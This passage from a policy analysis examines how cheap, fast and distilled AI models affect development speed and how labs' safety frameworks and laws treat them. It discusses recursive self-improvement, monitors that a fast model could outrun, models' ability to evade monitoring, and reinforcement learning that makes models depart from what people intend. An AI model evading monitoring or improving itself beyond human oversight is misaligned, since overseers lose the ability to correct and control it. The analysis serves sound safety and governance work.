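This is good evidence that revenue from successful products pays for chips, but much weaker evidence that revenue from cheap products does. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than OpenAI's even though ChatGPT is more famous and Anthropic's models are rarely the cheapest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms, several of which are known for low prices, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

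A price war could easily leave AI companies with less money for research. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of demand on OpenRouter was −1.11. At that elasticity, a seller that cut its price tenfold would sell about 13 times as many tokens, and its revenue would rise by 29%, though an estimate based on small price differences may not hold for such a large cut. But many of the new customers would come from other sellers. If the elasticity of the whole market were −0.5, a tenfold cut by every seller would triple usage and reduce total revenue by about two thirds.

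Budgets are growing fast, which also limits how much time extra money can save. Suppose a product lets its developer spend 10% more on compute. If spending was already growing fourfold a year, the developer would have reached that level of spending 25 days later anyway. Doubling the budget would save six months. The gain can be larger if a product raises the rate of growth. A budget that grows threefold a year takes three years to rise 27-fold, while one that grows fourfold a year gets there about seven months sooner.

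One cheap release among many probably adds a little to a developer's budget without changing how fast the budget grows. Selling AI to the public at all has mattered more, since investors would hardly have funded such growth year after year without the prospect of customers. That growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but that continued scaling would then require an economic transformation.

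### DeepSeek R1 and what its rivals changed

The best-known case of rivals responding to a cheap product began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 was no more capable than the best existing models. It was about level with OpenAI's o1 in competition mathematics and behind it on the hard GPQA science questions, and OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3. But R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60. DeepSeek also published the weights and offered R1 in a free app that showed the model's reasoning, while in ChatGPT only paying subscribers could use o1.

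Within a week the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, cutting its value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many investors had seen DeepSeek's statement that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost only $5.6 million, and they feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. The figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had published it in December, a month before the crash, so the popular app seems to have drawn attention to a result specialists already knew about, much as ChatGPT had done.

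The large companies did not cut their spending plans, although those investors' view implied that a cheap model would slow the growth in computing power. Four days after R1's release, Meta had said it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and it kept to that after the crash. In early February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced $75 billion, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Amodei argued at the time that companies put efficiency gains into training smarter models because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them. Most of these budgets were probably settled before R1 appeared, so they are stronger evidence that R1 didn't reduce spending than that R1 increased it.

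Altman praised R1's performance for its price and promised to "pull up some releases". On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model for the first time. But three days before R1 came out, Altman had said o3-mini was about two weeks away, so R1 can't have changed the release date by much. R1 may have influenced the decision to include free users, which Altman announced three days after R1's release. OpenAI then began showing users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it published open-weight models. In China, Baidu made its chatbot free and said it would publish its next model's weights.

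Nearly all of these changes concerned price, access and openness. R1 therefore helped start a race to offer better performance for the price, but there is little sign that its low price made a new most capable model arrive sooner. The paper released with R1 may have done more to speed up later capability. It explained how to train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not explained for o1, and other developers could use the method in stronger models.

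### Models that help build their successors

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done the most detailed outside study of whether AI speeds up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent pace on well-specified tasks with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

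| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have been advancing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, although compute was still growing and the earlier pace probably depended on that growth. So for this period, the research route explains the acceleration better than the money route does.

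The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The result also depends on private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

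METR did not separate the effect of cheaper or faster models from that of more capable ones. Public prices matter little here because Anthropic's researchers don't pay them. The number of chips each agent needs matters more. Suppose the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning take up half the computation in a training run. If engineers cut the computation for those attempts by 90%, the whole run needs 55% of the computation it did before, and the same chips can complete about 1.8 times as many runs.

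Cheaper coding agents help less if people remain the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR considered a model of research in which every result needs a fixed amount of work other than coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, even instant and free coding could at most double their output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions. One reader wrote that faster coding let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

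Agents can't yet do all of the remaining work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of API credits, but the article concludes that they are not yet capable of such research. METR similarly found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said AI is speeding up its research too, but OpenAI describes its coding agents' performance as uneven.

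In October 2026, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's own capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

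No more than seven weeks after that report, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He was describing AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

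The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but they may partly describe different things. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth. AI could help a lab finish and release such variants sooner without making its best model improve any faster. The October report is probably better evidence for the period it covers, because it gave measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was promoting new products. The report doesn't rule out a speed-up at Anthropic, or at Google since then.

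### Effort taken from the next peak

Cheap and popular products can also delay the next advance in peak capability, because chips running a product can't train a model at the same time. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research and moves 20,000 of them to a new product. Research loses a fifth of its computing power in the first year. If the product then earns enough to rent 40,000 more chips for research, research has 120,000 in the second year and makes up the loss by the end of that year. If the product is free and attracts no investors, research never recovers the loss.

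Work on cheaper products may have slowed Google's progress at the frontier. In July 2026 its most powerful model in development, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule, while the company had just released a series of smaller, more efficient models. But *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that current and former employees told Axios poor morale had contributed to the delays. Their reported comments don't show that the small models took chips or people from the large one. Senior leaders also have limited time to divide between research and products. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has described his time as split "about half and half" between research and improving the app, according to Turing Post.

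How much research a product displaces depends on the work involved. The people who design a chat window would probably not otherwise be improving pretraining, so a better interface takes little effort away from advancing the frontier. Engineers who make models efficient might well have worked on larger models instead, but their results often help with both. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This added capacity benefits both customers and developers who need to train their next model on millions of tasks. Products therefore seem most likely to divert resources from research when they need many chips and bring in little money.

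### The case for letting people see what AI can do

Even if useful products do speed up AI, holding them back might be worse. Christiano's overhang argument is that people underestimate AI when they can't use it, so they invest less and progress is slower for a while. Meanwhile, chips improve and researchers have new ideas, so unused potential grows. When people finally see what is possible, they invest all at once, and progress is faster than it would have been. Christiano thinks such an abrupt change would be more dangerous, because people would have less time to adapt to each new ability and learn from its failures.

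OpenAI has defended gradual release on similar grounds. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives the public and institutions time to understand what is happening and respond. It also said that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive relatively soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early AGI would have less spare computing power to use.

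The argument works only if progress is faster after a delay than it would have been without one. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 60 points on a capability scale. The table compares an early product with two versions of a three-year delay.

| Case | Points per year, first three years | Points per year afterwards | Reaches 60 points | Time from 24 to 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early product | 12 | 12 | After 5 years | 3 years |
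| Delay, then full catch-up | 8 | 18 | After 5 years | 2 years |
| Delay, no catch-up | 8 | 12 | After 6 years | 3 years |

If capability later catches up fully to where it would have been, a one-year delay gains no time and leaves a year less for the most dangerous period. If it doesn't catch up at all, the delay gains the full year and doesn't make later progress more abrupt.

Popular and cheap products probably speed up later capability to some extent, although some of the ingredients would accumulate without them. If the cost of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the same budget buys 2.9 times as much computing power after three years. But much of the AI industry exists because of early customers. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after ChatGPT, and the world now has computing power equal to about 20 million of the company's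 H100 chips. If the public had discovered language models three years later, most of that computing power would not have been ready for them. Companies would first have had to build factories and data centres and train people to use them. Early spending can therefore enlarge the industry permanently, in which case delaying popular products also delays later capability.

Christiano expected the gap between what AI could do and what people believed it could do to close eventually, but it might be much better for it to close later. A commenter on his essay suggested that once people understood what AI could do, they could decide together not to rush forward. That would require governments or companies to agree in time, and a developer that holds back alone can't keep the gap open if its rivals release similar products. Christiano accepted in the same discussion that timing matters a great deal,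 and wrote that most work in science and engineering matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner. So hastening a discovery can do harm even if the discovery is inevitable.

It is also unclear how much delay is worth giving up for more gradual progress. An extra year may help safety researchers more if it comes later, when they can study the kind of model that worries them instead of only weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. The commenter was not convinced, because the same models would also help reckless people. The value of gradual release also depends largely on whether anyone acts on the warnings it provides. ChatGPT led to summits and open letters, but no developer stopped training because of it.

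The overhang argument was stronger for ChatGPT in 2022 than it is for most cheap releases in 2026. Hardly anyone outside the industry knew what language models could do before ChatGPT, but people learn little about AI's abilities when the price of a familiar one falls by 90%. R1 was a partial exception, because its free app let many people try a reasoning model for the first time.

The larger gap is now between the models that companies sell and the ones they keep private. METR's evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is clearest when it includes Anthropic's unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Selling such models would show the public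 what they can do, but would also give attackers access to them. METR's reports gave people some of the same information without any model going on sale, although Anthropic's redactions mean that readers have to take much of it on trust.

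## How safety policies and laws treat cheaper, faster and repackaged models

The early-warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed is based on what a model can do. Most safety rules for AI companies similarly take effect when a model becomes more capable or a company releases a new one, so a company that changes only the price or speed of an old model may not have to review its safety again. The rules in force in late 2026 differ more on distilled models and new agent apps.

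### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger and the Critical threshold when it could create an entirely new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

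A release needs a review if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no earlier safeguards report covers the risks. A price cut or a faster tier leaves the model's weights unchanged, so neither would ordinarily need a review.

OpenAI must review distilled models that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model distilled from one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". If the original model was at or above High, this exemption doesn't apply, and OpenAI has to judge whether the distilled model could also reach the threshold and whether the original's safeguards are enough. It made this kind of judgement when it cleared Spark, its small, fast coding model.

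Packaging alone can trigger a review. An agent app built on an old model needs one if it represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", or if significant new features make the existing reports out of date. OpenAI tests models at their highest settings with the best surrounding software available, so in principle the original review should already account for better packaging. But OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound because people keep finding better software. Changing two settings later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that a first test can greatly underestimate what a model can do.

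### How price and speed could matter anyway

OpenAI considers cost when it decides which dangers to track. One condition is that the same harm could not have happened without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The High threshold for cybersecurity also covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI thus accepts that making a known harm cheaper can create a new danger, but its examples of releases that need a review don't include price cuts.

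Suppose an agent needs $10,000 of computation to break into a reasonably well-defended company. OpenAI might conclude that the expense still prevents large-scale attacks and rate the model below High. If, a year later, the same attack costs $100, that conclusion may be wrong even though the weights are the same. OpenAI could treat the cheaper service as an "updated deployment" and review it. Its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but no rule requires the group to reconsider a model when its price falls.

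Higher speed can weaken monitoring, which OpenAI may rely on to stop malicious users before they do too much harm. If it takes 30 minutes to detect and block an attacker, a model running at 54 tokens per second can write about 97,000 tokens in that time, while the same model at 750 tokens per second can write 1.35 million. A fast tier could therefore count as a significant change in deployment conditions, although OpenAI's examples of such changes are fine-tuning, published weights and new features.

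### OpenAI's revisions in 2026

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 because GPT-6 Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. New monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed. If OpenAI raised its prices by the same percentage, a $1 task would cost $1.20, so a safety measure can move the price-performance frontier backwards.

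OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was working on a framework to make this a formal requirement. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

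These changes move safety checks to before a model's release. That helps with powerful models that a company keeps private, but a price cut usually comes after all of these stages.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, with "each new model family release". A price cut or a faster tier does not require a new card, but Anthropic can consider it in the next risk report. A distilled model would get a card if it came out as part of a new family. A regular schedule lets Anthropic assess many small changes together, even if none would justify a review alone.

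Anthropic's thresholds cover how people use its models as well as what the models can do. One threshold concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Price could matter indirectly here, because a price cut could lead people to use a model in many more such settings.

Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 "does not advance the capability frontier" because Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier, scored higher. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to launch partners and a group of more than 40 other organisations, so Opus 4.7 could still have been an advance for everyone else. If Anthropic uses "frontier" the same way in its promise to wait 14 days, a cheaper model of equal ability will not trigger the wait.

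Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on capability. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when Google first releases a frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. A lower price or higher speed would not normally meet either condition. An agent app might, if it gave the model meaningful new capabilities.

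### The EU code and California's law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under the EU code, OpenAI must update its report on a model if its grounds for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined". Examples include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, a riskier integration into OpenAI's systems, and a serious incident. A new agent app could therefore require an update, and so could a price cut, but only if it materially increased the risk.

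OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It sees no need if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. OpenAI would have a good case for applying that last exemption to a distilled model that is weaker than its teacher in every dangerous respect.

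When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Those conditions could include a drop in price. For the $10,000 cyberattack, OpenAI could record that it will reconsider if the cost falls below $1,000.

The EU's AI Act also gives some weight to popularity. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can designate other models too. One factor is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A cheap model could come under the stricter rules partly because it is popular.

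SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Large developers have to explain how they decide which changes are substantial. A new price, speed or app would probably not count if the model itself stayed the same.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which may leave out some of the most capable ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The law also counts later training that a developer adds to an existing model, so a model can be covered even if no single run exceeds the limit. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for SB 53 in any case.

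A small distilled model can fall far below a compute limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 40-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 3.6% of California's limit and 36% of the EU's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no compute limit, so it can cover a small model with a dangerous ability.

Cheap models can also cause harm that rules on catastrophes may not cover. In its compliance document, OpenAI defines systemic risk to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If cheap agents enabled 20,000 separate thefts of $100,000 each, losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

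The table shows the most likely result under each policy or law.

| Policy or law | Price cut | Faster tier | Distilled model | New agent app on an old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Normally no, unless it weakens safeguards | If it could reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | If it substantially raises capability or makes old reports out of date |
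| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No separate review | No separate review | System card if part of a new family | No separate review |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | If it is a new frontier model or performs materially better | If it adds meaningful new capabilities |
| EU code | Only if risk rises materially | Only if risk rises materially | If the model is covered and not exempt as similarly safe | If the integration materially increases risk |
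| California's SB 53 | No | No | If it is a new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not, if the model is unchanged |

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting the frontier. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining results and argued that developers should use perplexity as a common measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

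To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text it did not see in training and records the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. For example, if the text is "The court dismissed the appeal yesterday", the developer records the probability the model assigns to "dismissed" after "The court", and does the same for each token that follows.

| Actual next token | Older model | Newer model |
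|---|---|---|
| dismissed | 25% | 50% |
| the | 80% | 80% |
| appeal | 50% | 50% |
| yesterday | 10% | 20% |
| Average of −ln *p* (the loss) | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity (e^loss) | 3.16 | 2.24 |

The newer model has a perplexity of 2.24, which means its uncertainty is, on average, about that of a uniform choice among 2.24 tokens. If its developer cut the price by 90%, moved the model to faster chips and built an app that lets it search the web, the model would still assign "dismissed" a probability of 50%, and its perplexity would still be 2.24. A limit on perplexity would not restrict any of these changes.

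A distilled model that is much smaller than its teacher usually has a higher perplexity, in which case a limit that allowed the teacher would allow the student too. OpenAI's measure also applies to the base model, so it would not reflect how much DeepSeek's small reasoning models improved at mathematics when DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for concentrating on pretraining, on the grounds that most other methods only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. But harnessing it better can greatly change what a model can do. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's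 progress in those years.

Perplexity does reflect one kind of efficiency, because it falls when a developer finds a way to train a better predictor with the same amount of compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz therefore considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

### How fast a limit would take effect

OpenAI measures the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss in the table. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematics model, and the further abilities would appear at about 2.0.

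Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the recent one. But the test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the trend might be an artefact of the measurement.

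Comparing losses across companies is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A limit shared by all companies would need to correct for this, for example by measuring loss per character.

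Even an effective limit on perplexity would not stop progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that when base models' perplexity stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models improved on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If that applied to closed models, a limit would slow progress by about half at most.

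### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, warning that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning and arguing that developers could easily evade the limit. As 凤凰网 reported, a developer could change its training in a way that worsened the measured loss without weakening the finished model. He also thought such a limit would encourage more reinforcement learning, which could make models more likely to depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

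Kaplan mainly wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He proposed tracking loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A cheaper or faster model could show up in that last measure, because a company could use the model to run more research agents or get results sooner.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a similar measure, the share of AI research that AI does, along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. The last of these could miss efficiency gains. If a company keeps 20% of its chips on research while its research agents become twice as efficient, the measured share stays at 20% even though the agents can do twice as much.

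Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. These ideas are still far from a working system of limits. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

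### Reasons for leaving these changes out

Thorough reviews are expensive because they can include outside experts, attempts by skilled testers to misuse the model, and laboratory studies. OpenAI releases models often, so it runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and saves the deeper studies for cases that need them. It also reuses safeguards from earlier releases. The three models in the GPT-5.6 family have 15 settings in total. If a deep review took a team four weeks, reviewing each setting separately would take 60 weeks of work. GPT-6 Sol had a replacement after seven days, which is less time than one such review would take.

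Under a similar principle in the EU code, a company's efforts to assess and reduce risks should be proportionate to those risks. Most price cuts probably add little risk if the safeguards work, because a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon will still refuse after its price falls.

Cheaper access also has benefits. Anthropic lists discounts of up to 75% for nonprofits and free credits for AI researchers as work for the public good. Requiring a new risk assessment before every discount would delay that access, usually for little gain in safety.

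These reasons are weaker when a safety decision depended on an attack being expensive or on monitors having time to respond. In those cases, a company could run a short check whenever a model's price or speed had changed tenfold since its last review. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year. Even if a single model's price fell that fast, a price check would be due only about every eleven months. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer would have to consider much lower prices, because it can't control what others charge afterwards.
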